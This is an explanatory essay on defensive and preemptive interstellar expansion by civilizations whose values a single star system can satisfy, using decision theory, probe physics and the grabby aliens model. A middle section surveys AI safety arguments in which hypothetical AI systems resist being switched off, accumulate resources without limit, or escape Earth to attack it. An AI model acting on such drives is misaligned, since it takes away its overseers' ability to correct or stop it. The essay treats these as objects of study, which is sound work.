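# Defensive and preemptive space expansion by civilizations that need only one star system

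## Satiable values and the distances between stars

Space expansion is the spread of a civilization from its home star to other star systems, by sending people, machines or both. The usual explanation is that a growing population, or a growing demand for energy and materials, exceeds what the home star can supply. In defensive expansion, a civilization instead claims other systems because it fears what someone else might do from them. The expansion is preemptive when the civilization moves before any threat has appeared, in order to get there first.

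Expansion is hardest to explain for a contented civilization, one that can meet all its wants within a single star system. A second star would give it light and rock it has no use for, and getting there would take a long voyage that uses a lot of resources. If it goes anyway, the reason is probably a rival, meaning any other party able to threaten the home system, whether aliens, a breakaway colony or a faction at home. Nobody has observed such a civilization, so the evidence comes from physics, the theory of preferences and human history, and the conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them.

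### What counts as enough

A contented civilization has satiable values, meaning goals that a finite amount of resources can fully or almost fully satisfy. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) call such goals "resource-satiable" in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which discusses the wealth that very advanced AI might create. One of their examples is a basic income. If world output grew 50 to 75 times, 5% of it would be enough to pay $40,000 a year to everyone alive in 2018. They add that it might not much matter whether an extremely rich state gave 0.1% or 10% of its output in foreign aid, as long as it gave something.

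Satiable values come in at least three shapes, which lead to different attitudes to risk.

Economists who study fair division call a goal satiable if a finite amount of resources can satisfy it completely. In *Fair Allocation Without Trade* (2012), a satiable agent can reach the maximum of its utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the agent wants them. The paper also makes a satiable agent insatiable by adding one resource that the agent wants without limit. This is a problem for anyone counting on civilizations to be content, because a civilization with a hundred satiable wants and one open-ended want, such as an archive that must keep growing, is insatiable.

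A bounded value also has a limit, but no finite amount of resources reaches it, so more resources always add a little value. The mathematician Robert Aumann argued that utilities ought to be bounded, and *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises his reasoning. If utility had no upper limit, then for any probability, however tiny, there would be some prize so large that the agent would trade a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, even though losing would leave the agent with something far worse. Few people think they would take the bet.

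Herbert Simon proposed the idea of satisficing in the 1950s. As *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes it, a satisficing agent searches until it finds an action whose quality reaches a set aspiration level, then stops looking. Theorists still disagree about whether such an agent is optimizing with limited resources for searching or whether optimization is the wrong concept altogether, a dispute described in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012). The answer makes a practical difference for a civilization with one star. If it stays home only because looking further takes too many resources, it will leave when travel takes fewer.

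Unbounded values have no upper limit. In the simplest case they are linear, so twice the resources give twice the value. The table below compares the four kinds of values using invented utilities. Each row has its own scale, so numbers can be compared only within a row. The bounded row uses the formula n / (n + 0.01), where n is the number of star systems the civilization holds.

| Star systems held | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
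|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bounded value | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.99999999 |
| Satisficing goal | not enough | good enough | good enough | good enough | good enough |
| Unbounded value | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1,000,000 |

These civilizations, each holding one system, would respond differently to a venture that brings a million systems if it succeeds and destroys the home system if it fails. The civilization with the hard ceiling refuses if there is any risk of failure. The satisficer already has an outcome that is good enough and has no reason to gamble. The civilization with the bounded value accepts only if the risk of failure is below about 1%. The unbounded civilization accepts as long as the chance of success is better than one in a million.

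For the civilization in the bounded row, a 1% chance of losing its home system lowers expected utility by about 0.0099, as much as the next million systems together would add. It may therefore care a great deal about a small danger even if it cares very little for territory.

It is debatable how much real values level off beyond one star system. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) scores possible futures from 0 for human extinction to 1 for the best future humanity could feasibly reach. A "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people who stay within the solar system scores 0.8 on the paper's illustrative bounded views and 0.0001 on its unbounded one. A civilization at 0.8 is only partly satisfied, since it would still accept a risk of almost 20% of losing everything for a chance at the best feasible future.

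Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe two ways a bounded value can fail to be satiable in practice. First, the limit may apply to the value of the whole universe. One civilization's contribution is then such a small part of the total that value rises almost linearly over the range it can affect, and it behaves as though its values were linear. Second, the limit may apply only to good things, so that a civilization with all the happiness it wants still cares about every instance of suffering around every star. Neither kind of civilization is contented in the sense meant here. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the remaining bounded views implausible as ethics, but that matters less here because a civilization can hold values that a moral philosopher would reject.

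### One star as a budget

The Sun radiates roughly 4 × 10²⁶ watts. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026) cites an estimate by the astronomer J. T. Wright that the solar panels now orbiting the Sun cover about 0.1 square kilometres and catch roughly 10⁻¹⁹ of its output. In a year the Sun emits about 1.3 × 10³⁴ joules, twenty trillion times the energy humanity consumed in 2022.

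One star could also support plenty of minds running on computers. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, estimates that a star surrounded by solar panels would supply enough energy for about 10⁴² computer operations per second. At the entry's admittedly rough figure of 10¹⁶ operations per second for one human-equivalent existence, that is enough for 10²⁶ such existences at once.

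*Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many solar panels a civilization would want, in order to work out whether a future space telescope could spot them on a planet of another star. It assumes that panels yield 5.4 watts per square metre of ground, as today's do. Covering all of Earth's land would then give 25,374 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). World consumption in 2022 was 604 exajoules, so 2.4% of the land would have been enough.

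According to one finding, human well-being may peak at an energy use of about 75 gigajoules per person per year. A future population of ten billion at that level would need 750 exajoules a year, and producing it would take 3% of the world's land. Thirty billion people, three times the peak that most United Nations models predict, would need 2,250 exajoules and 8.9% of the land, about the area of China and India combined. The planet receives about 5 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year, more than two thousand times that larger demand.

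Kopparapu and colleagues cautiously infer from this that if humanity can level off so far below its planet's limits, other civilizations may also have no need to expand for subsistence. The absence of visible galactic empires would then be less surprising. They connect this idea with the "sustainability solution" to the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why nobody seems to have spread through the galaxy if doing so is easy). They acknowledge that their argument depends on whether life tends to use all the energy it can get or only as much as it needs for an optimal existence, and they lean towards the second view without claiming to have shown it.

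The assumption that a civilization will need only one star system is a large one. World energy use grew by about 2.6% a year between 1850 and 2022. Kopparapu and colleagues calculate that at this rate, humanity would be using as much energy by 2377 as Earth receives from the Sun. At the same rate, demand would reach the Sun's entire output in about 1,200 years and double in the following 27. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could not reach the nearest star in those 27 years. A civilization that kept growing this fast would not stay content with one star, and it could not reach others quickly enough to meet its demand.

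Readers of Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, raised other doubts about the study. They wrote that the very rich set a standard that everyone else chases, that poorer ores take more energy to work, and that artificial intelligence pushes demand up even when the population is stable. These are fair objections to the figure of 75 gigajoules, but they weaken the conclusion less. If energy use per person were a hundred times higher, thirty billion people would still need under 5% of the sunlight that falls on the planet, though their waste heat would come close to warming the climate directly. Another reader argued that there will always be dissident groups who want to leave, so migration might become very slow without ever stopping. This objection is harder to answer with arithmetic. Kopparapu himself allows, in a statement on the same page, that such civilizations may settle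 nearby star systems, but he doubts that they would fill a galaxy.

### How far apart the stars are

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is about 4.2 light years away. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to get there, and a radio message and its reply would take more than eight. The next 10 to 100 stars lie within about 20 light years, according to *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012), so a reply could take up to 40 years and a voyage at the same speed up to 200.

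A tenth of the speed of light is itself an optimistic figure. Voyager 1, the most distant craft humans have launched, moves at about 17 kilometres a second and would need over 70,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima. Stopping is expensive as well. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, gives the least mass that a probe must have on its way in order to brake at its destination with a rocket:

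m = m(payload) × exp[(c/u) × artanh(v/c)]

Here v is the speed of the probe, c the speed of light and u the speed of the rocket's exhaust, which is about 0.119c for a fusion rocket and 0.04c for a fission rocket. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probe must weigh at least 2.3 times its payload with fusion and 12 times with fission. If the probe also used the rocket to get up to speed, the factor would apply twice, and the probe would have to weigh about 5 times its payload with fusion and 150 times with fission. Magnetic sails or other external brakes could remove some of this mass.

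If a settlement at Proxima turned hostile, the home system would learn of it 4.2 years later, and ships that left that day at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive 46 years after the event. If the settlement were 20 light years away, they would arrive after 220 years. Anyone already there would have to act on orders written at home long before.

### Probes that copy themselves

A civilization can expand without sending people by using self-replicating probes, uncrewed craft that build copies of themselves and other machinery from material at their destination. They are often called von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the theory of machines that reproduce. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) lists two essential parts, a propulsion system and a universal replicator, which is a factory that can make everything in the probe, including itself. The probe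 arrives, mines an asteroid or a small moon, builds a factory, and launches new probes toward the next stars. If every probe made two successors, forty generations would produce more probes than the Milky Way has stars.

*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* includes an example in which probes travel at a hundredth of the speed of light and hop up to 100 light years at a time. A hop of that length takes 10,000 years, and each probe then spends 1,000 years building its successors. Copying therefore slows the frontier only to ten elevenths of the speed of a single probe. The physicist Frank Tipler estimated that probes at about a tenth of the speed of light could cover the galaxy in some 200 million years, less than 5% of its age. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* gives the range of his results as 4 million to 300 million years, depending on speed.

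Carl Sagan and William Newman thought this argument went too far. They replied that if the number of probes grew exponentially, a single probe could turn the entire mass of the galaxy into copies of itself within two million years. Other doubts concern the engineering. *Exploration of the local solar neighborhood I* (2013) notes that a probe able to reach another star is much easier to build than one that can also make perfect replicas of itself there. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) adds that such probes could face the same limits on their spread as living things, so filling a galaxy might be almost as hard for machines as for a biological species.

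These doubts matter less over short distances. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that a civilization would want self-replicating probes for neighbouring systems but not ones that reproduce indefinitely, because distant systems are less of a military threat, each new system adds less knowledge than the last, and the voyages outlast the people who order them. If this is right, a contented civilization has the most reason to send probes to the systems that are easiest to reach. It would have to build only the first few, which would make the rest from local rock. Expense would then be a weak reason to stay at home, and the remaining question would be whether the civilization wants its machines in other systems at all.

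### Protective reasons to expand

A contented civilization might have any of the following reasons for claiming systems that it does not need:

- Sentinels, uncrewed stations or probes that watch a region without settling it, could report a slow fleet decades before it reached the home system.
- A buffer zone, a ring of systems around the home star that the civilization holds for protection and not for their resources, could force an attacker to start from further away.
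- Resource denial, which means occupying, using up or ruining systems, could keep a rival from building up its strength nearby.
- Claiming the neighbouring stars early might be cheaper than dislodging an expander, a civilization or breakaway group that keeps taking new systems with no intended limit.
- Outposts close to its own settlements could act against a breakaway colony, one that no longer follows the goals or orders of its founders, without waiting decades for ships from home.
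- A second inhabited system could keep the civilization alive if a relativistic projectile, an object that destroys by impact at a large fraction of the speed of light, wrecked the first.

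## Why a contented civilization might still want more systems

All of these measures use resources, but a contented civilization has resources to spare, and the case for expanding anyway begins with that surplus. It has five steps:

1. The civilization already has everything it wants. Its situation can hardly improve, but it would get much worse if the civilization lost its home system.
2. Resources beyond the point of satisfaction have no other use, so spending them costs the civilization almost nothing.
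3. Holding a second system would make the loss of the home system slightly less likely.
4. Even a tiny cut in that risk is worth more than almost nothing, so the civilization should claim the second system.
5. The same reasoning then applies to a third system, and to every system after that.

The energy needed to reach a second system would be trivial. A 1,000-tonne probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, which the Sun emits in roughly a microsecond. It is less clear that the civilization would give up only energy, or that a second system would make the first one safer.

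### Machines with modest goals

Much of this reasoning comes from writers on artificial intelligence, who wanted to know whether a machine with a modest goal would behave modestly. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It would try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It would also try to get more space, time, matter and usable energy, since these help with almost any goal.

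Omohundro's later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), connects the drives to space. Damage usually happens in one place, so an agent can protect itself by making copies and spreading them out. Most resources are in space, and whoever reaches a region first can stop others from using what is there. Either reason could lead a contented civilization to expand, even though it has no use for the resources itself. But an agent with copies would still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of its copies' commitment. A civilization would have the same doubt about its colonies.

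In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, including survival and resources. He then considers a superintelligent AI that, much like a contented civilization, cares only about what happens on its home planet. He argues that it could still use the resources of other stars to work out better ways of running the planet and to build ever stronger defences around it. Since self-replicating probes would make those resources easy to gather, Bostrom thinks the expansion might well continue indefinitely, even if each new system added much less than the last.

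Bostrom makes this argument for an agent with no significant rivals, surrounded by an uninhabited universe. He says the possible existence of other powerful agents complicates matters in ways nobody yet fully understands. His example is an awkward fit for defensive expansion, which a contented civilization would undertake because rivals may exist. The defences in his example guard only against natural hazards and the AI's own failures.

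An agent may also want more resources because it is unsure whether it has succeeded. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check adds less than the one before, but the AI will keep checking as long as it has nothing better to do. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this kind of outcome "infrastructure profusion". According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, even apparently self-limiting goals can lead to it. The summary suggests that an agent with a short time horizon, or with goals that take few resources to fulfil, would have less reason to build infrastructure.

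A contented civilization needs only so many resources, but it can never be completely certain of keeping them, so it might go on wanting more safety long after it has stopped wanting more of anything else. According to the Wikipedia article *Instrumental convergence*, the researcher Daniel Dewey makes this point about an AI that cares only about rewarding itself. Such an AI might keep gathering energy, space and time to make sure nobody could interrupt it.

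Part of the argument is a matter of logic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the plans open to an agent before and after it gains extra options. If the old plans keep their value and cost nothing extra, then

V*(Π₂) ≥ V*(Π₁) whenever Π₁ ⊆ Π₂

Here Π₁ is the original set of plans, Π₂ is a larger set that includes them, and V* is the highest expected value of any plan in a set. The result holds because the agent can always ignore the new options. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) relates this kind of reasoning to Good's 1966 theorem that free information never hurts an agent that maximizes expected utility. The paper warns that extending the idea to resources such as money and energy involves quite a bit of idealization.

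Real resources are rarely free in this sense. Acquiring them takes time and may provoke a response, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges. Sending armed probes to a neighbouring star gives others a reason to worry, and the civilization that sent them cannot undo this.

### Getting there before a rival

Expansion becomes more urgent if another civilization might take the systems first. Buhler (2023), in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, argues that civilizations whose values favour expansion will end up with more territory than others. He also raises an objection to his thesis, the "convergent preemptive colonization argument": agents with less expansionist values could colonize space first, to avoid falling behind, and pursue what they care about later. If they did, a civilization's values would be a poor predictor of how fast it expanded.

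Buhler's example comes from Carl Shulman, who in 2012 compared "Eudaimonians", who want as many people as possible to lead rich and happy lives, with "Locusts", who only want to spread. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to expand almost as eagerly as the Locusts. Buhler finds this thought-provoking but quite open to challenge.

The Eudaimonians would use every new system to create more happy people, so they are not contented in the sense used here. They expand now to have more to work with later. A contented civilization has no such plans, so it loses nothing if others claim territory first, provided that they leave its home system alone. Preemption makes sense for it only if a rival with many systems would be more likely to attack or better able to succeed. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* cites estimates by Robin Hanson and Tristan Cook that aliens will eventually colonize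 humanity's part of the universe if humanity does not expand, which gives a civilization at least one reason to worry about who arrives.

Some civilizations might also object to expansion itself. Buhler mentions agents who would hate to cause "space pollution". One reader replied that such scruples could be fatal. If the only way to reach the most advanced technology were to cover half of a civilization's planets with computer chips, a civilization unwilling to do so would fall to one that was willing. The reader added that there may be several routes to that technology, in which case a civilization could choose one it found acceptable.

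*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, imagines a world with several superintelligent AIs, some of which protect humanity on behalf of governments, companies or armies. These institutions might have no mandate or wish to colonize space. A hostile AI that escaped from Earth could then use everything the defenders had left alone, perhaps to build a laser with a beam wider than the planet or to steer a large meteorite towards it. The post, which its author calls a quick draft after a few hours' thought, concludes that defenders who stay on Earth would probably lose.

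The post turns this into a general rule, the "minimum viable defense theorem". If resources can bring decisive military superiority, defenders must use enough of them to beat any weapon that somebody could build from the rest. It is not a theorem in the mathematical sense, because the post offers no proof, but a simple model gives an idea of how much territory it would require. Suppose that T star systems are within reach, that the defender holds D of them, and that one attacker gathers all the others. The offence–defence balance, b, is the number of units an attacker must spend to overcome each unit that the defender spends. The defender is safe if b × D is at least T − D, which means that

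D ≥ T / (1 + b)

With 100 systems in reach and attack and defence equally efficient, the defender needs 50 of them. If an attacker must spend nine times as much as the defender, 10 are enough. One system is enough only if the attacker must spend 99 times as much.

The model exaggerates the danger because it assumes that a single attacker can collect everything and concentrate it in one place across many light years. The model also shows how much the rule depends on b. A contented civilization that already uses its whole home system is in a better position than the defenders in the post, who leave even the nearest asteroids to the enemy.

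One reader of the post doubted that the attacker would have the advantage even against Earth. The reader argued that structures in space are fragile, and that defenders on Earth might wreck a giant laser with a cheap projectile, at least until the attacker had far more energy than Earth could supply. The author agreed that this was plausible but thought it didn't change the argument, because the same could happen with an AI further out. The author thereby gave up the claim about Earth, so the argument now depends entirely on distant attackers, who would have to send their weapons much further.

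### Setting one risk against another

The five-step argument counts the danger that expansion removes and ignores any that it creates. Outside risk is the probability that an outsider destroys or captures the home system. Inside risk is the probability that the civilization loses the home system because it expanded, for instance because a colony revolts or a neighbour feels provoked. If these probabilities are small, a contented civilization should claim another system only if

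fall in outside risk > rise in inside risk + value given up

The value given up is measured as a share of the home system's total worth to the civilization. It includes any resources that still had a use and things such as a wish to leave other worlds untouched.

Suppose a civilization has a 50 in a million chance of losing its home system to outsiders over the period it cares about, and claiming a neighbouring system would cut this to 49 in a million. If nothing else changes, the claim is worth making, since it would save 10,000 lives on average in a home system of ten billion people. But if the claim also adds a two in a million risk from within, the total rises to 51 in a million, and 10,000 more people would die on average than if the civilization had stayed put. Having free probes would not change either result.

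Bostrom suggests in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* that a world government unsure of its own stability might prefer not to develop technologies that would make rebellion easier, even if they had good uses. Probes and distant colonies seem to be such technologies. The footnote is in tension with his argument that expansion might continue indefinitely, because a civilization with reason to hold back a technology may also have reason to stop using it.

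Even a very small inside risk can end the expansion. Suppose each new system removes 2% of the remaining outside risk, which starts at 50 in a million, and adds 0.5 in a million of inside risk. The civilization should claim 35 systems and stop, because the 36th would add more risk than it removed. If the inside risk per system were fifty times smaller, it should stop after 228. It would have a reason to go on forever only if the inside risk were exactly zero. The figures are invented, but the result will be similar in any model where the benefit of each claim shrinks towards zero and the inside risk does not.

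The civilization can also protect itself at home. Bostrom lists backup systems and perimeter defences among the uses of extra resources, and says that they could easily consume more than one planet's worth, but one star system usually has much more than that. If better telescopes and defences at home cut the risk from outside from 50 to 20 in a million, claiming another system that removes 2% of the remaining risk removes only 0.4 in a million. The new system is worth claiming only if it adds less risk than that from within. A civilization should therefore compare each new system with the best thing it could do at home, but advocates of expansion often compare it with doing nothing.

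### Ceilings, bounds and good enough

The rule above applies to a civilization with a hard ceiling, which gains only safety from a second system. Other kinds of satiable values lead to different decisions. The table uses the same two claims and the previous section's formula for the bounded value of n systems, n / (n + 0.01).

| Values | Claim cuts outside risk from 50 to 49 in a million | Same claim also adds 2 in a million of inside risk |
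|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | Claims | Refuses |
| Bounded value | Claims | Claims until it holds about 100 systems |
| Satisficer that accepts a risk below 100 in a million | Has no reason to claim or refuse | Has no reason to claim or refuse |
| Satisficer that accepts a risk below 49.5 in a million | Claims | Refuses and looks for another option |

Under the bounded civilization's utility function, a second system adds about 0.0049 to its utility, almost 5,000 times as much as a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of losing its home, so it would accept the extra danger for the resources. Each further system adds less, but the gain falls below one in a million, and safety becomes the deciding factor, only after about 100 systems. A civilization with 99% of everything it could want might therefore expand a long way to gain resources while describing its motives as defensive.

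A satisficer may stop expanding once the risk is low enough. It has no reason to lower the risk further, so the five-step argument no longer applies to it. But if a faction at home wanted to claim another hundred systems, and the risk stayed below the accepted level, a satisficing government would have no reason to object.

It is unclear how many civilizations would behave like this. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, one reader argued that people satisfice, meaning they settle for a good enough option, and that any sensibly designed mind would do the same because finding the best one takes too much time and effort. Another replied that human minds are messy because natural selection shaped them, and that someone writing a mind from scratch could give it a single utility function to maximize. If the second reader is right, a civilization that hands its defence to machines designed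 to reduce risk as far as possible might be less likely to stop expanding.

### How far ahead the civilization looks

Claiming another star system gives no protection until a probe arrives there, and a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes 42 years to reach even the nearest star. A civilization that plans only 40 years ahead therefore has no defensive reason to send one.

The effect of the time horizon depends on when the risks occur. Suppose a settlement cuts outside risk by one in a billion each year, but founding it carries a one-time inside risk of 100 in a million, perhaps because the launch alarms a neighbour. Over 1,000 years, the settlement removes only about one in a million of outside risk, so the civilization should stay at home. The settlement breaks even after roughly 100,000 years. Over a million years, it removes about 1,000 in a million of outside risk, ten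 times the risk of founding it.

If the inside risk is two in a billion every year, the settlement does more harm than good over any period, so planning further ahead does not help. Inside risk may even grow with time, since the settlers' descendants could develop very different goals from those of the people who sent them. A civilization that plans millions of years ahead has more to gain from protection, but it must also consider what its colonies will be like by then.

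Bostrom argues that discounting the future, or giving less weight to later events, would not make a civilization stop expanding at some point. The resources that a probe will win in 100 million years count for almost nothing today, but so does the cost of launching it then, so the comparison between them stays the same. This seems right for launches in the far future, but it does not apply to a launch today, which has its costs now and its benefits later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, protection that begins after 42 years counts for about 66% of its full value, and protection that begins after 200 years for about 14%. A contented civilization that discounts the future would therefore have less reason to claim distant systems than near ones, even if both made it equally safe.

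### Tiny probabilities

Nobody could measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of an interstellar attack. The estimate would come from models of rivals that nobody has seen, and its error could be thousands of times larger than the estimate. This matters most when the possible errors are lopsided. For example, a 1% chance that a new colony brings an internal risk of one in a thousand adds 10 in a million to the expected risk, ten times as much as a one-in-a-million cut in external risk would remove.

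Uncertainty about the benefits of expansion is not always a reason to stay at home. If an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, its expected value doesn't change, and a civilization that maximizes expected utility should still act on it. But a civilization that adopts the best-looking of thousands of possible precautions will tend to choose those whose benefits it has overestimated. So it would be wise to treat very small estimated benefits as zero unless it understands where they come from.

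The five steps also support contradictory precautions. A civilization could use its spare resources to send warships to every nearby star, in case a rival is on its way. It could also dismantle every starship and ban new ones, so that no breakaway colony could ever threaten it. Each policy would reduce some risk and use almost no resources needed elsewhere, but the civilization cannot follow both. Choosing expansion over the alternatives therefore requires an estimate of which danger is larger, not just spare resources and a reduction in some danger.

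*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related point about AI. Even if many kinds of intelligent agents would seek some power, they would not necessarily seek enough to disempower humanity, just as most people pursue money to some degree but few try to own everything. Bostrom would presumably answer that acquiring money takes effort, whereas self-replicating probes would let a civilization acquire star systems with almost no effort, so there is no obvious point at which to stop.

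That answer works only if the probes themselves are almost perfectly safe. Suppose an expansion programme cuts outside risk by one in a million and requires a million probes. If each probe has more than a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing the loss of the home system, through a fault in its goals or by provoking somebody, the programme makes the civilization less safe.

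## Who the rivals could be and when they would arrive

To estimate its outside risk, a civilization needs to know who might attack it and how soon. Its possible rivals are factions in the home system, its own colonies, life that evolves on nearby planets, and expanding alien civilizations. A faction at home could become dangerous within a century, but in the best-known model of expanding aliens, the typical wait before they arrive is hundreds of millions of years.

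### Factions at home and the energy a probe needs

Even if a civilization is contented as a whole, some of its members may not be. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) lists groups that might start settling space on their own. Some would want to fill the universe with happy people, some would do it for religious reasons, and some love space travel. Criminals and oppressed minorities might want to get away. As a civilization's energy supply grows, smaller groups can get enough energy for a launch.

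Most of the paper estimates how cheaply a civilization could send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. The calculation has five steps:

1. The part of the probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams. An acorn weighs about a gram and builds a tree that makes more acorns, so Armstrong and Sandberg consider this reasonable. As an upper limit they take 500 tonnes, from a cautious design of 1980.
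2. The probe carries a rocket only for braking. With a fission rocket it weighs 35 tonnes and travels at half the speed of light.
3. Machines take Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun. They start with one square kilometre of panels and use the energy from each new collector to mine more material. The planet is gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four.
4. Electromagnetic launchers, which stay behind, accelerate the probes with an efficiency of 50%.
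5. At least two probes go to each galaxy, in case one hits a grain of dust.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies reached | Energy of all probes (joules) | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 1.13 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 1.37 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
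| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 5.27 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times are based on the assumption that the collectors turn a third of the Sun's output into useful power and that all of it goes to the launchers. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. If there were ten times as many large dust grains, probes would have difficulty getting beyond the nearest galaxies.

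A civilization that wanted to reach only the 100 nearest stars would need far less. On the same assumptions, sending two fission probes to each star would use all the collectors for about 1.5 milliseconds, or for seven hours with the 500-tonne replicator.

Energy would not be much of an obstacle for a faction either. Launching one 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light takes about 9.7 × 10²⁰ joules, 1.6 times what humanity consumed in 2022, so no group could launch one today. But a group that controlled a billionth of the Sun's output could supply that energy in about two hours.

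A faction that settled at Proxima could build up its strength and come back. If its probe travelled at a tenth of the speed of light and its industry grew as fast as in the Mercury example, the faction could return after about 115 years (42 out, 31 building and 42 back). At half the speed of light, it would take 48 years. Building would probably take longer than 31 years, because Proxima is a dim star.

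Later research casts more doubt on how far such a spread would go than on how much energy it needs. In the simulations of *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), civilizations often died out or stagnated after taking a small part of the galaxy. Even when each colony could found three or more others, large regions often stayed empty because many planets were unsuitable for life. These results are a good reason to doubt that living settlers would fill a galaxy, but machines that can use any asteroid would have less trouble spreading.

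### Colonies and newly evolved life

A civilization's own colony could become a dangerous rival, but probably not for centuries or millennia, because the voyage takes decades or centuries and the settlers then need time to build an industry and develop goals of their own. A speaker on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours expects that humans will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, and suggests deciding before then what should hold for all their descendants.

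Armstrong and Sandberg are more hopeful about keeping control. In their plan, probes go straight from home to each galaxy and build machines there that send copies directly to the surrounding stars. Two or three generations of copies are enough to reach nearly every star this way. Fewer generations mean fewer chances for value drift, the gradual change of goals over successive copies.

Life on a nearby planet would normally take much longer to become a threat. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has only just produced a species that can leave it. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, examine five transitions that people often regard as difficult: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of humans. On average they came 840 million years apart. Animals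 appeared on Earth more than 540 million years ago, so a planet that has only microbes today is probably billions of years from spaceflight, and one with simple animals is perhaps half a billion years from it. Only a planet that already had something like apes could produce a rival within a few million years.

### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models expanding alien civilizations, called "grabby" civilizations. These spread in every direction at one common speed, visibly change the regions they take, and stop only where they meet one another. No new grabby civilization can start inside a region that another holds.

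The model is meant to explain why humans exist so early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, so most of the time in which life could evolve is still ahead. But if grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, any species that finds itself in empty space must have evolved before they arrived.

In the model, the chance that a grabby civilization has started in a given region by time t, if nobody else has taken the region first, is proportional to

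(t / k)ⁿ

The exponent n, the time constant k and the speed of expansion s are the only three parameters.

The exponent comes from the history of life on Earth. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that intelligent life depends on a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n of them, the chance of completing them all within a given time grows as the nth power of that time. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance.

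On the rare planets that succeed, the steps and the time left after the last one take up roughly equal shares of the habitable period. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, so with e steps each share should last about 5.4 / (e + 1) billion years. We can estimate e by treating a known interval as one share. The roughly 1.1 billion years that complex life has left gives 3.9 steps, and the roughly 0.4 billion years that the first life took to appear gives 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

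To set k, they treat today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations start. They do this because humanity has some chance of starting one within ten million years, and they see no reason to think its time or place unusual. The inference holds even if humanity never expands. They compare it to standing on a strange planet and judging that you could jump 1.3 metres high instead of the usual half a metre, which lets you infer that gravity is weak without jumping.

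The estimate of how fast grabby civilizations expand is based on our not having seen any. In the model, they hold between a third and a half of the universe by about now, and any region of theirs we could see would usually look much larger than the full Moon. We would probably see one if they expanded slowly. But at nearly the speed of light, they would arrive soon after their light did, so a species like ours would usually see nothing. Speeds below a third of the speed of light fit the evidence badly, and the paper concludes that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

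With these values, each grabby civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. These territories would be about 370 million to 2.5 billion light years across at the paper's figure of 70 million galaxies per cubic gigaparsec. The Milky Way has about a thousand times as many stars as the average galaxy in this count, so its chance of ever producing a grabby civilization is roughly between 1 in 100 and 1 in 30,000.

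Hanson and colleagues estimate that humanity's descendants would meet aliens in about 200 million to 2 billion years. They also give percentiles for two sets of parameters:

| Scenario | 1% have met aliens by | 25% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 6, half the speed of light | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| n = 12, three quarters of the speed of light | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

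These times assume that both sides expand at the same speed and meet halfway. The aliens would therefore take at least twice as long to reach a civilization that stayed at home.

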